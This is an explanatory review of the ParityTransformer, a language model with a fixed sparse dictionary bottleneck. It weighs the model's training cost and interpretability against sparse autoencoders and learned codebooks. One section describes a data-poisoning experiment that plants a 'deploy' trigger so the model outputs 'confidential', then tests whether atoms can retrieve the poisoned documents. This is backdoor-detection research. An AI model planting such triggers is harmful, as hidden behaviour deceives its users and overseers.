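| | Atoms | Active per token | Children scored per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (axes) | 1,024 or 2,048 | 16 | |
| Level 1 | Indices up to 32,768 | 32 | 256 |
| Level 2 (one small model only) | Indices up to 131,072 | 64 | 256 |

### What the models can do

Mack and colleagues trained every ParityTransformer on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared these models with dense models trained only until their loss was within about 1 percent of the ParityTransformer's. The table gives the loss on held-out text in nats (the unit when the loss uses natural logarithms), the perplexity on a varied text collection called the Pile, and the accuracy on two benchmarks. HellaSwag measures how often a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and LAMBADA measures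 how often it predicts a passage's last word. Lower is better for loss and perplexity, and higher is better for accuracy.

| Model | Loss | Pile perplexity | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, two levels | 2.808 | 17.65 | 38.5% | 31.1% |
| 1.3B, two levels, extra losses | 2.842 | 18.56 | 37.6% | 26.4% |
| 1.3B, dense | 2.828 | 18.23 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| 200M, three levels | 3.133 | 25.89 | 36.0% | 23.3% |
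| 200M, two levels | 3.158 | 24.57 | 35.0% | 21.9% |
| 200M, dense | 3.135 | 26.43 | 34.6% | 22.9% |

At a similar loss, the ParityTransformers do about as well as the dense models on the other measures. Mack and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck imposes no obvious ceiling on capability. The comparison suggests that the bottleneck doesn't ruin particular skills while leaving the average loss intact. It is weaker evidence against a ceiling, because the dense models were trained on far less text.

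With equal amounts of training text, a dense model has a much lower loss than the ParityTransformers. In *vanilla-small-20B*, a dense 200-million-weight model was trained on the full 20 billion tokens and evaluated on the same text as the ParityTransformers. Its loss was 2.853, compared with 3.167 for the two-level model and 3.143 for the three-level one. The two-level model's gap of 0.314 nats means its perplexity is 37 percent higher.

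That small dense model also comes within about 0.06 nats of the 1.3-billion-weight ParityTransformer, which has more than six times as many weights and was trained on the same amount of text. On the same hardware, the dense model trains on nearly seven times as many tokens per second.

### The cost of training

The extra cost has two parts: a ParityTransformer needs more tokens to reach a given loss, and it takes longer to process each token. Mack and colleagues put the first at 9.4 times for the 200-million-weight models (20 billion tokens against 2.13 billion) and 6.7 times for the 1.3-billion-weight ones (20 billion against 3 billion). For the second, they measured how many tokens per second each design processed in training. They included a bottleneck with a learned dictionary that is stored in memory and searched in full:

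| Size and levels | Dense | ParityTransformer | Learned dictionary, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200M, two | 1,410,000 | 958,000 (1.47 times slower) | 305,000 (4.62 times slower) |
| 200M, three | 1,410,000 | 684,000 (2.06 times slower) | 86,000 (16.4 times slower) |
| 1.3B, two | 255,000 | 209,000 (1.22 times slower) | 81,000 (3.15 times slower) |
| 1.3B, three | 255,000 | 165,000 (1.55 times slower) | Out of memory |

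Computing the atoms and searching by family together save a lot of time. The table can't show how much time each one saves, because the design with the learned dictionary does neither.

Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion weights costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a dense model of similar capability. Multiplying their figures for that scale gives 6.7 × 1.22 = 8.2, the low end of the range. The high end matches their two-level model with 200 million weights (9.4 × 1.47 = 13.8). The three-level model comes to 19, above the range. Each 1.3-billion-weight run cost only about $640.

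These multiples depend heavily on how the dense models were trained. Researchers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training, and the loss falls noticeably as they do, so a run stopped halfway looks worse than a shorter run that finishes its schedule. The dense model that reached a loss of 2.828 after 3 billion tokens had finished its schedule. Another dense run of the same size, planned for 26 billion tokens, needed 6.82 billion to come within 1 percent of the ParityTransformer's loss. Comparing against that run instead would reduce the token multiple from 6.7 to 2.9.

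Two model cards give further estimates, both from dense runs planned for 20 billion tokens. According to *vanilla-small-20B*, the small dense model matched the two-level ParityTransformer after 2.65 billion tokens and the three-level one after 3.18 billion, for multiples of 7.6 and 6.3. At the larger size, *vanilla-large-20B* lists a dense checkpoint that is very slightly worse than the ParityTransformer at 5.35 billion tokens and another that is clearly better at 5.98 billion, which puts the multiple at about 3.7. Combining these figures with the same slowdowns gives lower totals:

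| Model | Mack and colleagues | Model cards |
|---|---|---|
| 200M, two levels | 13.8 | 11 |
| 200M, three levels | 19 | 13 |
| 1.3B, two levels | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The higher figures are the better guide to how much extra training this route to interpretability takes, because someone who wanted a dense model of this quality would plan a short run and finish it. The 200-million-weight figures may be too low, because the dense model was already slightly better than the two-level ParityTransformer when it stopped at 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens, before its step size had begun to fall. The figures for the larger size are probably too high, because the dense model there was still 0.02 nats worse than the ParityTransformer and would have needed somewhat more than 3 billion tokens to match it.

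The larger model has the lower multiple in both sets of figures, which would be encouraging if the trend continued at larger sizes. But both models trained on 20 billion tokens, which is about 100 per weight for the small model and 15 for the large one. The small model's multiple may be higher because the model is small, or because it trained on so many tokens for its size that the bottleneck had become the main limit on its loss. Training the large model on 130 billion tokens, also about 100 per weight, would help to distinguish these explanations.

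### Comparison with weight-sparse transformers

Mack and colleagues present the ParityTransformer as a middle ground between interpreting a dense model after training and building a weight-sparse transformer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections, and the part of the network responsible for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability.

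On these figures, the ParityTransformer requires roughly ten to a hundred times less compute, but the two estimates measure different things. Gao and colleagues include the compute used to run the finished model, while the ParityTransformer's extra tokens are needed only once, during training. Once trained, it should take only moderately more compute to run than a dense model of the same size, although a much smaller dense model could reach nearly the same loss.

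The two designs also make different parts of a model easier to interpret. In a weight-sparse model, a researcher can trace a computation through individual connections. In a ParityTransformer, only the inputs to the MLP layers are sparse, while the MLP and attention weights are as dense as usual. So a researcher knows which 48 atoms went into an MLP layer but still has to work out what the layer did with them.

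Weight-sparse training may also come to require less computation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a model by Drori that joins a sparse core to a dense output layer and recovers more of the lost capability than fully sparse training does. But in November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described weight-sparse training as needing substantially more computation than ordinary training.

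### Which restriction causes the cost

A ParityTransformer's MLP layers work under several restrictions at once:

- **Fixed directions.** The atoms never move. The bottleneck also uses the same directions to decide which atoms to activate, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually learns separate vectors for that.
- **Few active atoms.** Each token gets 48 atoms in a two-level model, or 112 with three levels.
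- **A random hierarchy.** A sign vector can be active only if one of its parents is.

The limit on active atoms has a cost even when every direction is learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories, varying the width of the MLP layers and the number of neurons that can fire. Across these models, the loss was roughly proportional to

(width)^(−0.038) · (active neurons)^(−0.015).

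Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by about 3 percent, and offsetting that increase requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide. Their main model, with 8 active neurons per layer, needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss. These numbers don't apply directly to the ParityTransformer, which restricts the MLP's input, not its neurons. They do show that some of the ParityTransformer's disadvantage would probably remain if its dictionary were learned.

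The hierarchy's effect is easier to work out from the design. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, each sign vector has about 17 parents among the 2,048 axes. With 16 axes active, only about one in eight sign vectors is a candidate for a given token. The rest can't fire, however well they match x.

If x points exactly along one sign vector, all its coordinates have the same absolute value, so their sizes can't be used to identify that atom's parent axes. Sixteen axes chosen at random would include a parent only about one time in eight. To use the atom reliably, the earlier layers must also make one of its parent coordinates stand out, which takes up one of the 16 places for axes. Fewer places are needed when features that occur together share a parent, and training can assign features to atoms so that they do. But the generators determine in advance which atoms share parents, so some useful groupings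 may be unavailable.

The trained models don't show how much this matters. According to the model card *cayley-small-2L-mlp_in-20B*, adding a third level lowers the loss by 0.025 nats for the same number of tokens because the hierarchy is deeper. But the three-level model also has about four times as many atoms and more than twice as many active at once, and either could explain the improvement. It also takes 40 percent longer to process each token. An earlier version of the larger model, listed in *cayley-large-2L-mlp_in-20B*, encoded word positions differently and had a loss 0.015 nats lower, so a routine design choice can have an effect of similar size.

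Mack and colleagues don't report a comparison with learned atoms in an otherwise identical bottleneck, which would isolate the effect of the fixed directions. They also don't report a comparison in which the same fixed atoms are all scored for every token, which would isolate the effect of the hierarchy. They did run a learned dictionary in the same position in the network, but published only its speed and memory use, not its loss.

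## How interpretable the ParityTransformer's features are

Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer's atoms with SAE features in four ways: a standard benchmark, edits meant to change the model's answer, steering generated text towards a topic, and a search for poisoned training documents. In the first three, the ParityTransformer is the 1.3-billion-weight model with the extra losses. The SAE features come from a separate dense model with about the same loss that was trained on 3 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. These tests compare the whole design with the usual method, but they can't isolate the effect of fixing the directions.

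### One atom, two meanings

An atom in the bottleneck can have a positive or a negative coefficient. Mack and colleagues found that the two signs usually correspond to unrelated concepts rather than to opposites such as past and future, though they don't give a figure. The model card *cayley-large-2L-mlp_in-20B* describes this pattern at both levels of the dictionary. Mack and colleagues therefore count each atom as two features in their tests, which turns 32,768 atoms into 65,536 features.

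A later layer can easily tell apart two features that share an atom with opposite signs. A ReLU neuron that reads along u₁₇ responds when atom 17 has coefficient 2 and stays at zero when it has coefficient −2, while a neuron that reads along −u₁₇ does the reverse. But the two features can't both be fully present. If one contributes +2 and the other −1.5, the atom's coefficient is 0.5 and the second feature disappears. Training therefore has to pair features that rarely occur together. Most pairs of rare features do, whether or not their meanings are related.

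The designers made u₁₇ and −u₁₇ exact opposites, but training gave them unrelated roles. This is the most direct evidence from the trained models that an atom's direction doesn't determine its meaning. Learned atoms may behave differently. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes SAEs with signed coefficients so that one atom can represent both ends of a contrast. Nobody has compared how often opposite directions have contrasting or unrelated meanings in fixed and learned dictionaries under the same selection rule.

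The selection rule also affects what a coefficient's sign means. According to the model card *cayley-small-2L-mlp_in-20B*, the network passes each atom's standardised score into the sum, not its raw score, so a negative coefficient means that the score was below that atom's average. For example, an atom whose scores average 3 gets a negative coefficient for a score of 1.

### Classifying texts and describing features

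*SAEBench* (2025) is the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. Mack and colleagues applied it at layer 12, with TopK and Matryoshka SAEs as baselines. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients. A Matryoshka SAE also trains each of several nested groups of atoms to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, which encourages the smallest group to learn general features.

Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to classify a text, for example by its language or the profession of the person it describes. As *Shaped SAEs* (2026) explains, the tester averages each feature over the tokens of a text, picks the features whose averages differ most between the two classes, and fits a simple classifier to them. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

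Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a feature fires. One language model writes the description from examples. A second model uses it to predict whether the feature fires on other passages, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Small differences on these tests can be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on one SAE and calculated how large a difference between two single-run scores must be to be reliable. The table compares those thresholds with Mack and colleagues' results. It also includes feature absorption, a failure in which one feature activates in place of another on some inputs where the other should activate.

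| Test | Fixed dictionary | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 | 0.035 with one feature, 0.012 with five |
| Automated interpretability | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 | 0.016 |
| Feature absorption (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.807 | 0.180 | Not tested |

The fixed dictionary beats the TopK SAE on probing by 0.016. By Chanin's thresholds, that lead would be reliable if the classifier used five features but not if it used one. The thresholds may be too lenient, because they account only for the noise from repeating the test. When Chanin trained four similar SAEs from three random seeds each, every seed produced a different winner on one-feature probing. Mack and colleagues' result is good evidence that the fixed dictionary is about as good as the SAEs at this task, but weak evidence that it is better.

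The ParityTransformer's deficit is much clearer on automated interpretability than on probing, at four to six times the threshold. The two results are compatible because probing uses only the best features for each concept, while automated interpretability samples features at random. A dictionary could have good features for common concepts and still have many that are hard to describe.

The deficit matters less if the test is unreliable. SAEs with random parts can also score well on it, and *AbsTopK* omits it because other researchers have questioned its reliability. Still, a researcher labeling thousands of atoms automatically would probably get less accurate labels from this ParityTransformer than from either SAE.

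### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (2024) studies pairs of features in which the parent feature is present whenever the child feature is. For example, the parent "starts with S" is present whenever the child "short" is. An SAE can use one fewer active atom by adding the parent's direction to the child's atom. Then only the child's atom fires on "short", while the parent's atom still fires on every other S word. A researcher who relied on the parent's atom to find S words would miss "short" without knowing it.

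To measure absorption, the tester trains an ordinary classifier to find a direction for each first letter and identifies the features that best track that letter. The tester then looks for words where those features fail and another feature compensates. The fixed dictionary's near-zero score makes sense because a fixed atom cannot turn towards its parent's direction. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page ranks Matryoshka SAEs best on absorption among the SAE designs it covers, which is consistent with their lead over TopK here.

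But a network with fixed atoms can still do something similar. The earlier layers could activate only the "short" atom, and neurons in the next MLP could respond to it as they would to the letter S, because their input weights overlap with both atoms. A test based on the atoms' directions might miss this, since no atom would have to move.

The score would also be low if few atoms tracked first letters. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the absorption test also calculates how well the best single feature identifies each letter, which would help rule out this explanation.

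The fixed dictionary also came last on two benchmark measures of the effect of intervening on features. It scored 0.060 on one, against 0.175 for TopK and 0.398 for Matryoshka, and 0.001 on the other, against 0.080 and 0.275. Mack and colleagues note that the benchmark's developers don't recommend its intervention tests for models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Chanin advises against two of them altogether, because they can give an SAE worse scores the longer it trains.

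If the low scores do reflect something real, redundancy may explain them. When many atoms carry the same information, a few are enough to classify a text, but removing a few makes little difference.

### Editing features to change an answer

The editing test measures how many features someone has to change before the model gives a different answer. It uses three tasks that researchers had already studied in detail:

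- **Indirect objects.** After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary".
- **Gendered pronouns.** After "The nurse said that", the model tends to predict "she", while "doctor" in the same place makes "he" more likely.
- **Greater-than.** After "The war lasted from 1742 to 17", the model should continue with a later year.

Each trial pairs a source prompt with a target prompt that has a different answer. The tester encodes both at one layer, then makes one, two or four edits to the source's sparse code. Each edit is the one that brings the reconstructed vector closest to the target's. The final reconstruction replaces the residual stream at the final token. Every dictionary has 48 active features. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than four kinds of SAE on all three tasks, though its advantage was smaller on the indirect object task.

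One edit can change more in the ParityTransformer than in an SAE. Suppose the source has atom A active with coefficient 3, and the target has atom B there instead. In the ParityTransformer, one edit can swap A for B together with its coefficient. In an SAE, one edit changes one coefficient, so the same swap takes two. It would be fairer to compare one or two edits in the ParityTransformer with two or four in an SAE.

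The choice of layer may matter more. Mack and colleagues chose layers by replacing an MLP's output with its output on the target prompt and measuring how far the answer moved toward the target answer, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (all the way). For pronouns, the best layer was layer 1 in the dense model, with an effect of 0.94, and layer 6 in the ParityTransformer, with an effect of 0.15. For greater-than, it was layer 1 in the dense model and layer 10 in the ParityTransformer. The indirect-object task depends mostly on attention, so they used layer 11 in both models.

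They made these replacements at every token but made the feature edits only at the last one. In "The nurse said that", the last token is "that". At layer 1, most of the information about the occupation is probably still at "nurse", where later attention layers can read it, so editing "that" might do little even with a perfect dictionary. By layer 6, more of the information may have reached the last token.

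The difference in layers could explain the pattern of results as well as any difference between the dictionaries could. The ParityTransformer's advantage is largest on the two tasks where the dense model's layer is much earlier, and smallest where both models use layer 11. Mack and colleagues suggest instead that the advantage is small on indirect objects because their bottleneck affects only MLP layers. Replacing the entire vector at the last token with the target's vector would show how many answers could change at each layer.

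The scoring also has weaknesses. In the indirect-object task, if the target prompt replaces "Mary" with "Anna", an edit counts as a success when "Anna" becomes more likely than "John", even if the model still prefers "Mary". In the greater-than task, only 17 to 23 pairs per run were usable because the model often got the original prompt wrong. With 20 pairs and a true success rate of 50 percent, the measured rate could fall anywhere from about 28 to 72 percent by chance.

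### Steering generated text

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, to push the text towards a concept. Mack and colleagues tested steering on 100 concepts, such as religion, space and war. For each concept, they found the features that were more active on texts about it than on contrasting texts, and strengthened those features while the model continued 30 news openings. GPT-4o-mini then rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency.

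The ParityTransformer reached an average concept score of about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the dense model with an SAE, and its fluency fell less as the steering got stronger. Both scores indicate a weak steering effect, since the judge's instructions define 0.5 as "very subtle hints". An average of 0.23 could come from the concept dominating about one text in nine and being absent from the rest.

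The steering methods also differed. Mack and colleagues changed the ParityTransformer's features at every layer and the SAE's only at layer 12, because these choices had worked better for the respective models in early experiments. This is a reasonable way to compare each model at its best. They suggest that the ParityTransformer stays fluent because later bottlenecks discard the unnatural parts of the change. If so, a bottleneck with learned atoms might do the same, so the result doesn't specifically support fixed directions.

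### Finding poisoned documents

In the retrieval test, the fixed and learned dictionaries describe the same network. Mack and colleagues inserted "deploy" followed by "confidential" at 1,024 places in the training text and fine-tuned the small two-level ParityTransformer on that text. The version pretrained on 20 billion tokens then produced "confidential" on all 128 test inputs with the trigger "deploy" and on 7 of the 128 without it.

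They mixed 100 of the poisoned documents with 12,800 clean ones and tried to find them by similarity. Each query was an ordinary document with "deploy" inserted at a random place. They ranked the collection by how closely each document's activations, atoms or SAE features matched the query's, and counted how many of the top 100 were poisoned. Picking 100 documents at random would find fewer than one, since only 0.78 percent of the collection is poisoned. (The paper gives the rate as 0.078 percent, which doesn't match its own counts.)

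All three methods found more poisoned documents with the trigger than without it, but most of the documents they returned were still clean. The atoms did about as well as SAE features overall and especially well in later layers, such as layer 10. The SAEs had an advantage because one in eight of their training sequences contained the poison, but they also had to describe a network that had adapted to the fixed atoms throughout its training, which put them at a disadvantage.

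Using the atoms here also avoids training a separate SAE for each of the 12 layers. An index of active atoms can find matching documents without comparing the query with every document.

The ParityTransformer pretrained on 20 billion tokens generally did better than one pretrained on 10 billion, although Mack and colleagues tested the longer-trained model on only one of the five document collections. If features improve with more training, the dense model in the other tests was at a disadvantage, because it was trained on only 3 billion tokens. The stronger dense models in *vanilla-small-20B* and *vanilla-large-20B* are meant for fairer comparisons of interpretability, but so far their cards list only losses.

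### What can bypass the atoms

An SAE may find features that the network doesn't use. Mack and colleagues argue that the ParityTransformer avoids this problem because an MLP layer receives only the bottleneck's output, so structure that the bottleneck doesn't represent can't influence the MLP's computation.

The atoms and their coefficients capture essentially all the information that a single MLP layer receives. If two inputs produce the same atoms with the same coefficients, the vectors reaching the MLP can differ only in length, because the bottleneck restores the original length. That length can carry little information because the vectors are normalised before the bottleneck.

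The atoms don't fully account for the network's computation. Suppose the bottleneck in layer 5 discards the fact that a sentence is a quotation. That fact stays in the residual stream, where it can affect which tokens an attention head in layer 6 copies information from. The copied information may then activate atoms in layer 6, but a researcher looking only at atoms wouldn't see why. The final layer also reads the residual stream directly, so a feature can affect the prediction without activating an atom.

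Even within an MLP, a feature can be a pattern across many atoms. The choice of which 48 atoms are active can carry almost 400 bits per token, not counting their coefficients.

One way to investigate how interpretable the features are is to train an SAE on the bottleneck's output. If the SAE mostly recovers the network's own atoms, those atoms are probably natural units for describing the activations. If it finds other directions that are easier to describe, the network may be working with combinations of atoms. The model card *msae-3L-on-cayley-v1* describes such an SAE, with 21,504 atoms, trained on layer 6 of a small ParityTransformer. The other two SAEs in the set cover the bottleneck's input and a dense model (*msae-3L-on-vanilla-v2*). The cards don't include interpretability scores.

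### The missing control

Nobody has reported these scores for the same architecture with a learned dictionary. A direct comparison would keep the bottleneck, family tree, selection rule, extra losses and the atoms' starting positions the same, but let training move the atoms. This looks feasible at the smaller scale. At the speed Mack and colleagues measured for their slower design with a learned dictionary, training on 20 billion tokens would take about 18 hours on four graphics processors.

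If the learned version scored about the same on every test, the sparse bottleneck would account for the results, and fixing the directions would be only a relabelling as far as these tests can measure. If it did better on automated interpretability, the fixed directions would be making atoms harder to describe, which would explain at least part of the gap with SAEs. If it showed much more absorption, fixing the directions would have the real benefit of stopping atoms from firing in place of one another.

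A second control would use a different fixed dictionary, such as the parity hash with a random seed matrix, and keep the same family tree. Similar scores would support Mack and colleagues' hypothesis that any nearly orthogonal dictionary will work. If the scores differed by more than they do between training runs with the same dictionary, that would mean the particular arrangement of overlaps matters. Each version would need several runs because SAE scores vary so much with the training seed.

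## Fixed against learned dictionaries

Without that control, the best evidence comes from comparisons of random and learned directions in other settings. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

They trained the SAEs on activations from two finished language models. The dictionaries had 32 times as many atoms as dimensions, which meant 73,728 atoms for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained three kinds with random parts:

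- **Frozen decoder.** The atoms are random and never move. Only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The atoms start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The vectors that detect features are random. Training adjusts only the thresholds for activation and the decoder.

The paper's headline comparison gives four pairs of scores, with the random version first: 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These scores come from different baselines. Only the probing score belongs to a fully frozen decoder, and the other three belong to the soft-frozen one. (The body of the paper gives its interpretability as 0.88.)

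The table lists each baseline separately for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active atoms. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. In the editing test, the tester replaces some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact, such as the country, and how well it preserves the others, such as the language.

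| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, drawn to match the activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

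No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder with the 0.69 probing score also used some information from the data, because its atoms came from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees, so it can become 0.8u + 0.6v, where u is its starting direction and v is any perpendicular unit vector. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and training can raise an atom's cosine with a chosen feature from there to about 0.6. An atom can be useful without getting within 37 degrees of a given feature, though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that it has essentially no chance of starting that close. Even when they limited the turn to 18 degrees, explained variance was 0.691,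 about 60 percent of the way from uniformly random atoms to fully trained ones.

Fixed random atoms reconstruct real activations about as well as they would reconstruct noise. For a random unit vector in 2,304 dimensions, the squared inner products with the 160 best-matching atoms out of 73,728 average about 10/2,304 and total 0.69. All 160 atoms point somewhat towards the vector, so they partly duplicate one another, and the best fit captures only about 0.69/(1 + 0.69), or 41 percent, of the vector's squared length. A small correction for chance overlaps raises this to 43 percent, which matches the measured score. For Llama, the estimate is about 31 percent and the measured score was 27 percent. The learned atoms score far higher because they capture structure in the activations that uniformly random atoms don't.

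### Weak scores or adequate directions

The similar scores on the other tests may mean that the tests are too weak to detect whether an SAE has found the network's features, or that random directions are good enough for these purposes. Korznikov and colleagues favour the first explanation, and some of their less prominent results strongly support it.

An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, since it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. One frozen decoder for Llama failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing accuracy at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. A uniformly random decoder of the same design also scored 0.485. On Gemma, the frozen decoders scored about 0.56 and the trained SAE scored 0.72, so the frozen decoders' gain over 0.5 was only about a quarter of the trained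 SAE's.

Probing has a similar weakness. One SAE with a frozen encoder reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly worse than a constant vector would, but its best single feature classified texts with 65 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for the trained version. For almost any concept, a few of 73,728 arbitrary functions of an activation vector will correlate with it. Random-feature methods rely on a similar effect.

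The best evidence on automated interpretability comes from the reverse experiment, which randomises the network and lets the SAEs learn normally. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the larger models, the SAEs' interpretability scores were similar to those for the trained networks. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared.

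A random network still gives the token "Tuesday" a consistent starting vector, so an SAE can learn an atom that is accurately described as "fires on Tuesday". Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' atoms stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while the trained networks' atoms responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Measuring that range for the ParityTransformer's atoms would help show whether they represent more than individual words.

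SAEs can also miss the true features even when they reconstruct the activations well. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of atoms and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, mostly those that occurred most often. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while the others recovered almost none.

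These artificial activations resemble those of a network trained with a random fixed dictionary. Researchers studying such a network would already know the true directions and would only need to work out which were active, though interference could still make that difficult.

So the tests are weak, and the second reading is only partly right. Fully random directions reconstruct a finished network's activations much worse than learned ones do. This difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and baselines. On probing and editing, the trained SAE was significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons.

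### Finished networks and networks that can adapt

A random atom can fit a trained network poorly because the network's feature directions are already set. Suppose the network represents "French" along (1, 0), and a later neuron reads along that direction. An SAE that has only a fixed atom at (0.6, 0.8) to represent this feature can best approximate it with a coefficient of 0.6, which produces (0.36, 0.48). The later neuron then receives 0.36 instead of 1, and any neuron that reads along (0, 1) receives a false signal of 0.48.

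If the network trains with the atom in place, the atom doesn't have to match a direction the network has already learned. Earlier layers can learn to write "French" along (0.6, 0.8), and the later neuron can learn to read along it, so the neuron receives 1. The atom can still be a bad choice if it overlaps with others that are often active at the same time, or if training gives it a meaning that nobody can describe. But low scores for frozen SAEs provide little evidence about either problem, because the language model in those experiments could not change.

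*Codebook Features* (2023) provides some evidence that this adaptation matters. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman inserted learned dictionaries into trained transformers, then trained the whole network further on its original task. Each dictionary replaces an activation vector with the sum of the k atoms, or codes, with the highest cosine similarity to it. The codes have no coefficients, so each is either on or off. In early experiments, they kept the language model fixed and trained the codes only to reconstruct its activations, which gave significantly worse results.

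The clearest result comes from a small transformer that predicts moves between 100 numbered states. It had codebooks after its attention heads and MLP layers, with one active code in each. Codes that tracked particular states did so with 97.1 percent precision on average, compared with 70.5 percent for the best matching neurons. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another made the network predict as though it were in the second state. However, with one active code per codebook, only 64 percent of the network's moves were valid, compared with 97 percent without codebooks. Allowing 128 active codes raised the share of valid moves to 96 percent.

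The bottleneck made the model worse at predicting ordinary text too. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model with 410 million weights had a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia articles. With eight active codes after each attention head, its loss was 2.74, slightly higher than the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million weights. With 64 active codes, the larger model's loss was 2.55. Tamkin and colleagues did not test fixed codes in the same place, so their results can't show whether fixed codes would have raised the loss more.

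### Fixed grids and learned codebooks for images

Fixed and learned dictionaries can be compared directly in image models, where either can fill the same role. A VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder) compresses an image into a grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and reconstructs the image from the result. The codebook is the dictionary, and each grid position has exactly one active atom, with a coefficient of 1. A second model can then learn to generate new images as sequences of codebook entries.

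*Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer et al., 2023) replaces the learned codebook with a grid that stays fixed during training. The method, FSQ, reduces each vector to a few numbers and rounds each number to one of a few levels. With three numbers and three levels each, there are 27 possible codes, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, 1). The encoder still learns which image patches map to which grid point.

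On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, an image generator scored 4.53 with a fixed grid of 1,000 codes and 4.51 with a learned codebook of 1,024. The score, called FID, measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. In other tasks, such as colouring photographs and estimating depth, the fixed grid was 0.5 to 3 percent worse. The fixed grid used all its codes, while the learned codebook used 81 percent. In smaller experiments, results with the learned codebook got worse beyond about 1,000 codes, while results with the fixed grid kept improving.

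Mentzer and colleagues explain that the encoder and decoder are flexible enough to compensate for the difference between the two partitions. They can cancel this difference more completely than a trainable matrix can. The decoder receives only one of K vectors at each position, so a sufficiently flexible decoder can map any K distinct vectors to any other K. In principle, fixing the codebook therefore only relabels the codes, and any difference in quality has to come from the limited size of the encoder and decoder or from how well training works.

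In 2023, training problems held learned codebooks back. The nearest-entry rule sends a training signal only to the code it selects, so codes that start far from the data may never move. *LGQ* (Altun, Cakiroglu and colleagues, 2026) let every code receive a signal and penalised uneven use. Of six designs with 16,384 codes tested in the same image model, its learned codebook reconstructed images best, ahead of FSQ's fixed grid. The penalty was essential, because only about 20 codes remained in use in a shorter run without it.

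This result reverses the earlier one, in which fixed grids did better at large codebook sizes. Altun and colleagues attribute it to the fact that learned codes can gather where the data are dense. However, the two designs differ in dimension as well as in whether the codes move, since the learned codes have 64 dimensions and FSQ normally has fewer than ten.

Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, also found that modern learned codebooks lose less information than scalar codes, the family that includes FSQ, given the same number of codes and the same distribution of incoming vectors. This follows partly from the definitions, since every scalar grid is one possible codebook and the best unrestricted codebook therefore can't be worse than the best grid.

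Matching the incoming vectors allows a fair test of the codebooks themselves, but it also stops the encoder from adapting to each one, so the comparison is more like fitting a dictionary to a finished network. The experiment by Altun and colleagues is more relevant to fixed dictionaries because the encoder and decoder could adapt to each codebook during training.

Learned codebooks can also use fewer dimensions than their designers gave them. *Continuous First, Discrete Later* (2026) reports that an audio model with 512-dimensional vectors had only four effective dimensions, even though it used all 4,096 of its codes. An image model had two to five. FSQ's recommended grids have three to six dimensions, so fixing such a grid may give up less than the difference in nominal dimensions suggests.

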